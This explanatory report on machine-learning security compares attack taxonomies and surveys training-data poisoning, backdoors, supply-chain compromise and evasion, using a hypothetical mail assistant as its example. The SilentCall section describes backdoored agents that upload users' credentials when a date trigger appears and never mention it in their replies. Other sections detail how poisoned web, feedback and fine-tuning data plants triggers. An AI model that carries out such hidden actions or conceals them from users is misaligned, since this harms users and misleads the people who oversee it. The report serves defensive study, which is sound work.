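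SEI also argues that what counts as an attack depends on what the system is for. Suppose a model counts the people in a video frame and can save a small picture of each one. At a locked door where everyone must use a badge and a PIN, the count helps catch people who slip in behind someone else, and the saved pictures help with audits. In a pharmacy, the same model counts customers waiting in line, and the security policy requires picture saving to be off because it would reveal who the customers are. If a winter hat hides people from the model, the door has a security hole, but the pharmacy only has a less accurate count. In SEI's view, this is true even if somebody designed the hat to fool the model. Saving pictures, by contrast, is a security problem only in the pharmacy.

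Two systems can have the same code, entry points and exit points and still need different defences. For that reason, SEI says nobody should call a machine learning system "secure" without naming the attacks and resources in question.

The wide boundary around the mail assistant includes the company's office network, its payroll clerk and its cleaners, and most of the resulting list would be the same for a company that sold accounting software. SEI also warns that engineers can build a secure system from vulnerable parts, or an insecure one from secure parts, so a careful study of each component doesn't settle how safe the whole is. The narrower boundaries are better for researchers who want to know what machine learning adds. The wide boundary is the right one for a company that has to protect a product, because it can't leave out the payroll clerk if the clerk's password gives access to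 the server that stores the weights.

### How NIST sorts attacks

NIST replaced the 2019 draft with a new one in 2023, and in the 2025 edition Vassilev and colleagues partly agree with SEI. They cover generative systems as well as the classifiers that dominated the earlier literature, and they consider the software around a model as well as the model itself. But they concentrate on attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the platforms where models run to the ordinary taxonomies of computer security.

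Vassilev and colleagues separate predictive systems, such as classifiers, from generative ones, such as language models, and then sort attacks in four ways.

The stage of an attack is when it takes place. Attacks during training are forms of poisoning, in which the attacker controls some of the training data, its labels, the model's parameters or the code of the learning algorithm. Attacks after deployment include evasion and attempts to extract private information.

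The goal is the security property the attacker wants to break, which can be availability, integrity or privacy (usually called confidentiality elsewhere in security). For generative systems, the goal can also be misuse, which means getting around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model.

Capability is what the attacker controls. Predictive systems have six categories of attacker capability: training data, the model, the data the model receives in use, source code, the ability to query the model, and "label limit". Label limit is a restriction, and it applies to attacks in which the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels.

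An attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete, in white-box attacks, to little or none, in black-box attacks, where the attacker uses the system as any customer would. Researchers study white-box attacks to see how well a defence holds up in the worst case. Most real situations probably fall somewhere in between.

Suppose a stranger tries to get a private file by mailing the assistant's customer a letter that contains hidden instructions. The system is generative, the stage is deployment and the goal is a breach of privacy. The stranger controls some of the text that the model reads, and may know which open-weight model the company started from but not how the company changed it. The classification would be the same if the instructions came in a shared document that the customer had saved, so it omits a difference that matters to the person deciding whether to filter the mail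 or the documents.

NIST doesn't use "surface" or "vector" as a category. Vassilev and colleagues use both words in their opening pages, where they write that the data-based nature of machine learning opens up new "vectors" and that flaws in generative systems expose a broad "attack surface". NIST prints the terms defined in its glossary in small capitals, but both words are in ordinary type in these pages. NIST's general definition of an attack surface would have worked, but Vassilev and colleagues don't tie attackers' capabilities to points on a system's boundary.

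### How ATLAS sorts attacks

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, publishes a catalogue called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of what intruders do in conventional networks. ATLAS groups attackers' behaviour into broad tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data. Each tactic contains more specific techniques for achieving it, and some techniques have sub-techniques. ATLAS also includes mitigations and case studies of real incidents and exercises.

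The catalogue grows quickly. Version 5.0.0, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists under September 2025, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies. It also introduced a grade for how much evidence supports each technique. "Feasible", for instance, means the technique has worked in a research setting. According to *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from the security vendor Vectra AI, version 5.1.0 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques and 42 case studies by November, and version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026.

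MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, May 2026). By then, a joint project with companies including Microsoft and JPMorganChase had helped add or revise more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and had extended the catalogue's coverage of agents and language models. Any count of techniques will therefore soon be out of date, but the catalogue is still organized by tactic and technique.

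ATLAS does not treat surface and vector as levels either. In its ATLAS fact sheet, MITRE mentions "attack surfaces" in passing, noting that adding AI enlarges those of existing systems. ATLAS gives defenders a list of things that attackers do, and only some of the entries name routes.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection, proposes a classification called PIAtlas, which sorts injections by how an attacker constructs them. The survey finds that only three of ATLAS's named techniques for language models, retrieval and agents describe construction, along with the list of strategies under a fourth, jailbreaking. It excludes ATLAS's direct, indirect and triggered sub-techniques of prompt injection from PIAtlas because they are delivery channels. It excludes the poisoning of an agent's tools because that is a delivery channel and also concerns a stage of the system's life. It excludes "AI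 agent clickbait", which baits agents that browse the web or operate a computer, because it names a target as well as a channel.

ATLAS lists routes, targets and methods together. The list is still useful to a security team that wants to know what to watch for, but the number of techniques in it is not the number of attack vectors.

### Attack types are not routes

Writers on machine learning often use "attack vector" and "attack surface" even more loosely. A post on the site of O'Reilly, a technical publisher, lists data poisoning first among several "plausible attack vectors" for a typical machine learning system. Data poisoning is an attack type, because it is what the attacker does to the model, and the post's heading does not specify how the poisoned data gets in. Vassilev and colleagues use "surface" in a similar way, describing attempts to get round a model's safeguards as "another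 surface for high-stakes AML attacks" (AML is adversarial machine learning). Those attempts are a kind of attack, and they can reach a model through the same prompt as ordinary requests.

In 2020, SEI objected to a related confusion in terms. The draft used "attack" for a method, but other security glossaries use the word for an actual assault on a particular system. SEI proposed calling the methods "tactics, techniques and procedures". It also noted that "poisoning" already had a meaning in network security, where it refers to corrupting the records that computers use to look up Internet addresses.

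The loose usage misleads because one type of attack can arrive by several routes. To create a backdoor, for example, an attacker usually adds examples containing a trigger pattern to the training data, then presents the trigger to the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by controlling the source code, particularly when the model's owner has paid a more powerful organization to do the training. Someone who controls the model can put a trigger directly into its parameters. A company that thinks of "the backdoor vector" as a single route may screen its training data carefully but overlook backdoors introduced by a training contractor or contained in weights downloaded from a stranger.

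In ordinary data poisoning, an attacker can also slip examples into a dataset before training or target a model that keeps learning while in use, which Barreno and colleagues call an online learner. Papernot and colleagues mention spam filters and intrusion detectors among the systems where such attacks have been common. An attacker can change an online learner slowly by sending it messages that look like everyday traffic. These changes may be hard to detect, and screening a dataset before training would not stop them.

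The confusion also works the other way, because one route can carry many types of attack. Email can bring the assistant a letter with hidden instructions, a letter worded so that the model misjudges it, or thousands of letters meant to keep it busy. A single list of attacks becomes awkward, as NIST's index of attacks on generative systems shows. The index groups attacks by the property they violate, so indirect prompt injection appears three times, under availability, integrity and privacy. It also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which identifies where an attack comes from but not which property it violates.

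The two ideas overlap, because an attack type narrows down the possible routes, sometimes to a handful. A causative attack passes through training by definition, and an evasion attack requires the attacker to influence the model's input. This overlap may be why people use the terms interchangeably. But an engineer who has to place a filter still needs to know which of the remaining routes the attacker can use.

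### The surface of the mail assistant

Manadhata and Wing describe an attack surface as a triple of methods, channels and untrusted data items, $\langle M, C, I \rangle$. They developed it for programs without machine learning, but it fits most of the mail assistant. The system boundary here encloses the running product.

| Part of the mail assistant | Place in the triple | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|
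| Code that accepts the customer's request | $M$, direct entry point | The customer, or someone who has taken over the account |
| Code that searches the mailbox | $M$, direct entry point | Anyone who can send the customer mail |
| Code that searches the files | $M$, direct entry point | Anyone whose documents the customer keeps |
| Code that assembles the prompt | $M$, indirect entry point | All of the above |
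| Code that runs the model | $M$, indirect entry and exit point | All of the above |
| Code that sends replies | $M$, direct exit point | Whoever receives the replies |
| Connections to the customer and the mail system | $C$ | The customer, and people who send or receive mail |
| Stored messages and files | $I$ | The people who wrote them |
| The weights file | $I$ | The original developer, or someone who tampers with the download |
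| The public collection of business letters | Behaves like a member of $I$ | Anyone who contributed a letter |

The table shows that the customer's request, a stranger's letter and the contents of a saved document come in through different direct entry points, but the model receives them all in one prompt. An analyst would need to list the model as well as the direct entry points, because listing only "the prompt" would miss the separate routes that lead to it, which a defender can close one at a time.

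The triple does not include people. A persuasive email to the employee who chose the collection of letters might change what the company trains on, but that employee is not a method, channel or stored file. The triple also excludes the test letters the company uses to check each new version, because the running product never opens them. SEI's wider boundary would include both.

The public collection is harder to classify than the rest, because an untrusted data item has to be one that the system itself reads or writes. The mail assistant never reads the collection while working for a customer, but the fine-tuning program read it months earlier. If the system boundary encloses only the running product, the collection lies outside it and its effects enter through the weights file. If the boundary encloses the company's whole operation, the fine-tuning program is part of the system and the collection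 is an untrusted data item.

The collection is a route for attack, much like a mail server's configuration file, and an attacker can use it long before anyone is watching. The model the company downloaded also has many authors whom the company cannot identify.

The effect of a malicious letter is harder to undo than that of a malicious line in a configuration file. An administrator can delete the line and restart the server, and the line no longer affects the server's settings. If the company deletes the letter from the collection, the assistant behaves exactly as before, because the letter's influence is already in the weights. To remove that influence with any confidence, the company would have to go back to the model from before fine-tuning and train it again without the letter.

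## How can a model be compromised before it is deployed?

The business letters were the last data to shape the mail assistant's weights. Before that, the original developer trained the model on web text and then on the judgments of paid raters, someone published the weights as a file, and the company loaded that file with third-party software. An attacker could have interfered at any of these steps, but attacking each one requires a different kind of access, and researchers have much better evidence about some than about others.

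### Poisoning changes what training minimises

A training program adjusts the weights $w$ to make the model's average error on its examples as small as possible. Suppose there are $N$ clean examples, on which the average error is $L_{\text{clean}}(w)$, and an attacker adds $n$ more, on which it is $L_{\text{poison}}(w)$. The program now minimises

$L(w) = (1-\varepsilon)\,L_{\text{clean}}(w) + \varepsilon\,L_{\text{poison}}(w), \qquad \varepsilon = \dfrac{n}{N+n}$

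*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) analyses poisoning as training on a mixture of clean and poisoned examples. The attacker changes only the data. The training program runs as designed and finds weights that fit both sets of examples. Altering an existing example has much the same effect as adding a poisoned one, since it removes one example from the clean set and adds one to the poisoned set.

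When the poison is meant to plant a backdoor, a model lowers $L_{\text{poison}}$ by learning the attacker's chosen behaviour for inputs that contain the trigger, such as an unusual phrase. This barely raises its loss on the clean examples, which lack the trigger, so the finished model does well on ordinary tests.

Researchers long assumed that the share $\varepsilon$ decides whether poisoning works, as the formula suggests. In 2024, for instance, Zhang and colleagues gave their attacker 0.1% of the pretraining data, the web text from which a model first learns language. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, far more than most attackers could place. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether the number $n$ matters instead. If it does, a bigger dataset gives a developer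 little protection.

### Text from the web

An attacker who wants to poison web text has to control something that a developer's crawler will copy. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues showed two ways of doing this. One uses datasets that are only lists of web addresses, so each user has to download the content separately. If the owner of a listed domain has let it lapse, an attacker can buy it and change what later users receive. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), about $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset.

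An attacker could also poison training data by editing Wikipedia, which most developers include. Wikipedia's editors usually remove vandalism quickly, but a dataset built from a periodic copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copy was made. Souly and colleagues report a 2023 estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining dataset.

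Wikipedia is a small part of the web, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at public comment sections, where a stranger can add text to somebody else's page. They estimated the chance that a planted comment ends up in training data by multiplying the chances of passing each stage:

$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page takes comments}) \times P(\text{text extracted}) \times P(\text{passes filters})$

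Comment systems appeared on 3.4% of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that many developers use. Software that extracts a page's main text kept 71.9% of the comments tested. The developer's filters then kept 5.5% of pages. Of the pages filtered, 28.8% passed simple rules about length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Multiplying 3.4%, 71.9% and 5.5% gives about 0.13%.

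At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents in the final dataset must try roughly 190,000 pages, most of which have no comment section. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could reach that many. They replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages rather than posting on real sites, and they acknowledge that many sites may block bots in ways a saved copy doesn't show. They also tested only one set of filters, from the openly documented Dolma 3 dataset, and commercial developers may filter differently.

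Advertisers also place text on other people's pages, but poison in an advert would not reach the training data because the extracted text didn't include the content of adverts.

Some developers also have a model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from planted nonsense and repeated instructions, but about two-thirds of planted claims of fact or opinion kept their meaning. Rewriting would therefore protect less against an attacker who wants a model to favour a product than against one who wants it to break down.

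### The study behind the figure of 250

The target of 250 documents comes from a study by Souly and colleagues, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. The smallest model therefore trained on about 12 billion tokens and the largest on about 260 billion.

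The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. To separate the effects of model size and the amount of clean text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of clean text. They trained each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random starting conditions, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters from an ordinary document, followed by a fixed trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase and write normally otherwise. This is called a denial-of-service attack because it makes a model useless on any text that contains the trigger. The researchers chose it partly because they could measure it as soon as pretraining ended, whereas many other backdoors, such as one that makes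 a model write insecure code, show up reliably only after further training for the task.

To measure success, they gave each model 300 clean excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. For a text of $T$ tokens to which the model gave probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$, perplexity is

$\exp\!\left(-\dfrac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step, so gibberish scores high. Souly and colleagues counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

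With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250 or 500, it worked at every size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Training on twenty times as much clean text did not weaken the attack and made little difference to when the backdoor appeared. The timing depended on how many poisoned documents the model had already trained on.

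The number of poisoned documents needed to install the backdoor was "near-constant" across model sizes, but the strength of the backdoor varied more. If anything, the smallest model was the hardest to poison. Anthropic's charts show that with 250 documents, its perplexity had risen by about 240 by the end, compared with 400 to 500 for the two largest models. With 500 documents, the final increase was between about 355 and 460 for all four sizes.

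Souly and colleagues also tested a different behaviour on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They resumed its training from the halfway point with poisoned text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples. Packing many of them into one batch made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

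Halder and colleagues' theory suggests a reason why the share might matter so little, although they studied something else, the decline in a model's general quality as $\varepsilon$ grows. They prove that under certain smoothness conditions, a small share of poison moves the trained weights by about

$-\,\varepsilon\, H^{-1} g$

where $g$ is the gradient of the poisoned examples' error at the best weights for the clean data, and $H$ measures how sharply the clean error curves upward there. On this formula, half the share would produce half the movement. But the proof requires the clean error to rise in every direction away from its minimum. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the clean error barely depends on what the model does after the trigger, so it is probably almost flat in the directions a backdoor uses. A tiny share could then still move the weights a long way. This is an inference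 from the theorem's conditions, and Halder and colleagues don't apply it to backdoors.

Souly and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, and nobody knows whether the pattern holds for much larger ones. They planted only simple behaviours, and previous work had found it harder to plant others, such as writing insecure code or ignoring safety rules. Most importantly, they didn't test whether the backdoors survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they trained the German-switching model for at least 1,700 more steps on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

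Anthropic adds that an attacker's main difficulty is probably getting any particular page into the dataset, rather than the number of documents. Someone who could guarantee a place for one page could make it longer. This is a fair reason not to read too much into the 250. The figure also fits Graf and colleagues' comments only loosely, because they averaged 37.5 words, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens.

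### Harder behaviours and further training

Two studies from 2026 tested what happens when a developer further trains a poisoned model on clean data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on agents that run commands on a computer. The attack was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server whenever the trigger appeared, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

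Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into an agent through three stages of training on clean data: example conversations and commands, then pairs of answers with one marked as better, and finally tasks whose results a program can check. One trigger for the poisoned behavior was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which might appear on that company's machines without the attacker planting it.

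The poison also came in two forms. Some documents were sample conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the harmful command, and others stated the rule in ordinary prose, as though documenting how a system worked. The prose form was far more effective. For the file-path trigger and the largest model, 92.7% of test requests produced the command at least once in 32 attempts when the poison was in prose, compared with 3.2% when it was in sample conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training overwrites a habit of responding in a certain way more easily than it corrects something the model has learned as a fact.

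The figure of 92.7% needs the qualification about 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify it by saying that an attacker gets many chances and needs only one success. The rate for a single attempt is lower, as these results for the prose form show:

| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
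| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

An attack that works even half the time is a serious problem for a program that controls a computer. Models trained without poisoned data never produced the command, and poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger. The poisoned models also performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

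But a poisoned share of 0.1% here means roughly half a million short documents. With 250, the attack failed in every run, for both triggers. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of requests, or in 0.07% of single attempts. At about 200 tokens each, those 2,500 documents contain roughly as much poisoned text as the 250 in the earlier study. That amount reliably produced gibberish in a raw model but almost no harmful commands in a finished agent.

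The absolute number did not predict success well either. In Hu and colleagues' tests with 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rates in 32 attempts were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% for the three sizes, from smallest to largest. Each rate came from a single run, so chance may account for much of the difference. Hu and colleagues also cite the 2025 study as evidence that such backdoors survive later training, but Souly and colleagues say they did not assess this.

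Graf and colleagues got a less alarming result with poison that had no trigger. They planted comments praising one brand over a competitor, then measured how often models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters preferred the praised brand. With 0.1% poison in transcript form, the raw models' preference shifted by about 19 to 21 percentage points at every size. After clean training on example conversations, the shift was 7.4 points for the smallest model and 2.6 for the largest.

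In Hu and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the effect remaining after clean training grew with model size. The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but it is possibly because a general preference affects many ordinary answers, which gives clean training many chances to change it, while clean training rarely touches a behaviour that appears only after a trigger. If so, an attacker's hidden instructions survive clean training better than propaganda does, at least in models this small.

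### Labels and human feedback

People supply many of the judgments that a model learns from after pretraining. In a classifier's training data, these judgments are labels such as "spam" or "not spam". An attacker who controls the labels can make them incorrect without altering the examples, and training then fits the model to the incorrect labels.

Developers usually fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare two answers to the same question and mark the better one. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. To corrupt this training, an attacker needs to control some of the ratings, either by working as a rater or by gaining access to where the developer stores them.

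Rando and Tramèr showed in 2023 that poisoned human feedback can plant a backdoor. In their attack, malicious raters mark the harmful answer as better when the question contains a trigger. The reward model then gives high scores to compliance with harmful requests that contain the trigger, and the language model learns to comply. The poison reaches the language model through the developer's own safety training, but this route is less direct than adding text to a dataset because the poison must first affect the reward model.

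Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on the pairs of answers, as Hu and colleagues did in their second stage. Souly and colleagues cite experiments by Fu and others that poison this kind of training too. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests such poisoning with a topic as the trigger, so that the poisoned model writes negatively whenever a question concerns artificial intelligence. In that work, the poison enters mainly through a public benchmark, a set of test questions that developers may include in training because they want to score well on it. In one task, the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time in some scenarios with 100 poisoned examples, but less than 8% of the time in others, even with twice the share of poisoned examples.

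Most evidence on raters as attackers comes from experiments of this kind. Souly and colleagues note that an attacker might infiltrate the contractors who write or collect such data, but that researchers have studied the practical side of this much less than web poisoning.

### Outsourced training and downloaded weights

Someone hired to train a model can poison it directly. *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, describes a customer who sends training data to a contractor, gets back the trained weights, and checks their accuracy on examples the contractor has not seen. The paper shows that a malicious contractor could pass this check and still deliver a compromised model. One of its models recognised road signs correctly but classified a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed limit sign. The customer's test signs had no stickers, so the accuracy check did not detect the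 attack.

This is the origin of the backdoor idea in machine learning. In the same year, Chen and colleagues described a version in which the attacker only adds examples to the training data. Such an attacker must add few enough poisoned examples to escape notice. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out, however, that a malicious model builder can poison any share of the data, even all of it. Defences tested only against a few per cent of poisoned data may therefore fail against such a builder.

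The mail assistant's company downloaded a model from someone it had never met, which carries much the same risk as hiring a contractor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) acted as a dishonest publisher of open-weight agents. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks by running commands, and made two copies of each. In the clean copy, the system date was before 2026. In the poisoned copy, the date was in 2026 and the assistant also ran a command that uploaded the user's credentials to an attacker's server.

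Pallakonda and colleagues used these conversations to fine-tune two open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The fine-tuned models ran the extra command at least 99.6% of the time on test requests dated 2026, and at most 0.6% of the time on the same requests with earlier dates. In the main tests, they never mentioned the upload in their replies to the user. The original models, given the same command and its result, mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

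Each poisoned conversation was an ordinary one with a command inserted and the assistant's reply left unchanged. The models therefore learned to reply as if the command had never run, and nobody had to train them to conceal it. A customer who reads only the agent's summaries has no way to notice the command.

On 18 standard benchmarks, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored about as well as the original. The 4-billion-parameter model scored around 6 points lower, which an attentive user might notice but would have no reason to attribute to a backdoor.

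An attacker can hide a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that many people download to adjust a model they already have. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) tests poisoned adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The backdoor worked occasionally when 2.7% of the adapter's training data was poisoned and about half the time at 3.5%. Accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 94.5% and 96.8% at every level of poisoning, so a user who measured only that accuracy would not have noticed the backdoor.

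### Two harms in one model file

A downloaded model file can harm the company that loads it, whatever the model has learned. Many older model files use pickle, Python's format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and those instructions can call other functions, so loading the file can run a program that the sender chose. Python's documentation warns against loading pickle files from untrusted sources. Newer formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

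A malicious pickle file runs code on the machine that opens it, so it can do harm even if the model's weights are sound and the model never produces a token. For the mail assistant, that machine might be an employee's laptop, where the code would run with the employee's permissions. In traditional security terms, this is an ordinary software attack. The company can prevent it by accepting only formats that store numbers rather than code, or by opening the file first on an isolated machine.

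A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, survives conversion to a safe format because the conversion copies the weights. A virus scanner will not find it either, because the file contains no malicious program. The backdoor has no effect until someone runs the model and the trigger appears, and the damage then depends on what the model can do. A poisoned model that only answers questions might give a wrong answer, but one with the mail assistant's tools could send a customer's files to a stranger months after the company opened the download.

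A single file can contain both malware and a model with harmful behaviour, and checking for one does not reveal the other. A company cannot learn how a model behaves from a "no malware found" notice on its download page. Likewise, a team might test a model's answers at length without noticing that the file has compromised the laptop they are using.

### Fine-tuning data

The company fine-tuned its model on letters from strangers, and using outside data this way is common. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) lists public instruction sets, crowd workers and users' own conversations as sources of third-party fine-tuning data. An attacker also benefits from waiting until fine-tuning, because the backdoor then has less later training to survive.

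Souly and colleagues repeated their main test during fine-tuning with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an existing assistant model. They trained it to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The same held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to the weights. Both models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger.

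Pallakonda and colleagues tested the relationship further using their credential-stealing backdoor. In 161 training runs on the 4-billion-parameter model, they varied the number of poisoned examples from 25 to 3,181 and the number of clean ones from 795 to 3,181. They counted a backdoor as installed if the trigger worked at least 90% of the time.

No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, however small the clean set was, and installation became common from about 1,000. Near that boundary, the outcome depended heavily on the random starting conditions. Four runs that differed only in those conditions ended with almost identical training error, but the backdoor's success rate when triggered ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

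Clean examples did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered them, the model tended to run the harmful command even without the trigger. Of the 36 installed backdoors with at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of ordinary requests. Only 7 of the 27 with more poisoned than clean examples stayed that low. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to install the backdoor but not so many that it fires without the trigger. That number is hard to choose without knowing how much clean data the victim will use.

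*Pick Your Poison* shows that the same number of poisoned examples can have very different effects depending on which examples are poisoned. In three experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, only this choice changed, while the clean data, trigger and target behaviour stayed fixed. The attack's success rate ranged from 3% to 80%. Most researchers choose the examples at random, so their results may underestimate what a careful attacker could do. The thresholds of 250 and 750 are therefore specific to the behaviours and selection methods tested, and a defender can't assume that a dataset with 200 suspicious entries is safe.

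An attacker who contributes a few hundred business letters to a fine-tuning collection could plausibly teach the assistant to write nonsense after a certain phrase. Teaching it to send out files on a trigger might take more letters, or better-chosen ones, and the letters would have to get past whoever selected the collection. A company that fine-tunes on 2,000 letters could have a person read all of them, which no developer can do with a few hundred billion tokens of web text. But a person reading letters one at a time might not notice a pattern spread over hundreds of them.

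### The software around the model

Every step so far ran on software, most of it written outside the company that used it. An attacker who controls the training code could change the data or the weights as they pass through, without contributing any examples. Someone who compromises an ordinary library that the product uses can target passwords and customer data without attacking the model. The second kind of attack hit LiteLLM in March 2026.

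LiteLLM is an open-source Python library for calling language models from many different providers. People normally install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions to PyPI on 24 March, version 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52 UTC.

FutureSearch (2026), the company that first reported the attack to PyPI, says the release stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs automatically at startup, so the malicious code could run even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. The attackers seem to have written this file carelessly. The security company Integrity360 says it launched more and more copies of itself until FutureSearch's system crashed, which is how the researchers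 found it. The 1988 worm was noticed in a similar way.

LiteLLM believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a third-party security scanner that its automated release process used. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because that image specifies exact versions of its components and did not pick up the new releases from PyPI.

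No model's weights changed in this attack, as far as these accounts show. If the mail assistant had used LiteLLM to reach its model, the company could have chosen its weights and letters perfectly and still lost its passwords, and inspecting the model would have revealed nothing wrong. The usual methods of software security worked fairly well once someone noticed the attack. LiteLLM (2026) says it had the two compromised versions deleted by 16:00 UTC and found no sign of compromise in the previous 20. By contrast, a developer who discovers poison in a pretraining dataset has no clean model to go back to unless they kept one from before they added the poisoned data.

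Sources disagree about how long people could download the malicious versions. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, whereas Integrity360's timeline has PyPI blocking downloads at 13:38, about three hours after the first release. In between, according to Integrity360, the attackers flooded the public report of the problem with automated comments and used the maintainers' accounts to close it. A team that installed LiteLLM at noon that day would be safe according to LiteLLM but compromised according to Integrity360, so the installed version is a better guide than the installation time. The public advisory from OSV (2026), a database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, lists both malicious versions.

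## How can a model be attacked while it is in use?

Once the mail assistant is running, its weights no longer change, so an attacker can't alter it through training but can still target its input text, its output, and the software and machines that run it. An attacker needs only the customer's email address to reach the input, but usually needs a network connection to the company's machines to break into the serving software.

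### Evasion

An evasion attack changes an input so that a trained model gets it wrong. Suppose a model with weights $w$ receives an input $x$ whose correct answer is $y$, and $L$ measures the model's error. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage within a limit:

$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)$

The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the altered input close to the original, so a person would still give the answer $y$. For an image, researchers often measure the size of $\delta$ by the largest change to any one pixel.

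Training holds the examples still and moves the weights to reduce the error. Evasion does the reverse, holding the weights still and moving the input to increase the error, and an attacker who has the weights can use the same calculus. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that a single step is often enough:

$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$

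The fast gradient sign method, introduced in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", moves every pixel up or down by a small amount $\varepsilon$, whichever raises the model's error. In the paper's best-known example, a classifier labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. The change to each pixel was about the smallest that an ordinary image file can record.

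Tiny changes to an input can fool a model, and one explanation is that their effects add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds the results. If the weights have an average size of $m$ and the attacker shifts every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total changes by $\varepsilon m n$. A small colour image has about 150,000 values, so with $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.007$ the total moves by about 10.5, which could easily change the answer. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out and move the total by only about 0.03. Models can therefore cope well with blurry photographs and still fail on images altered on purpose.

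An attacker without the weights can send many variants of an input and keep the ones that lower the model's confidence. The attacker can also build the altered input against a different model for the same task, because such inputs often work on both. For the mail assistant, the attacker could use the public model behind it.

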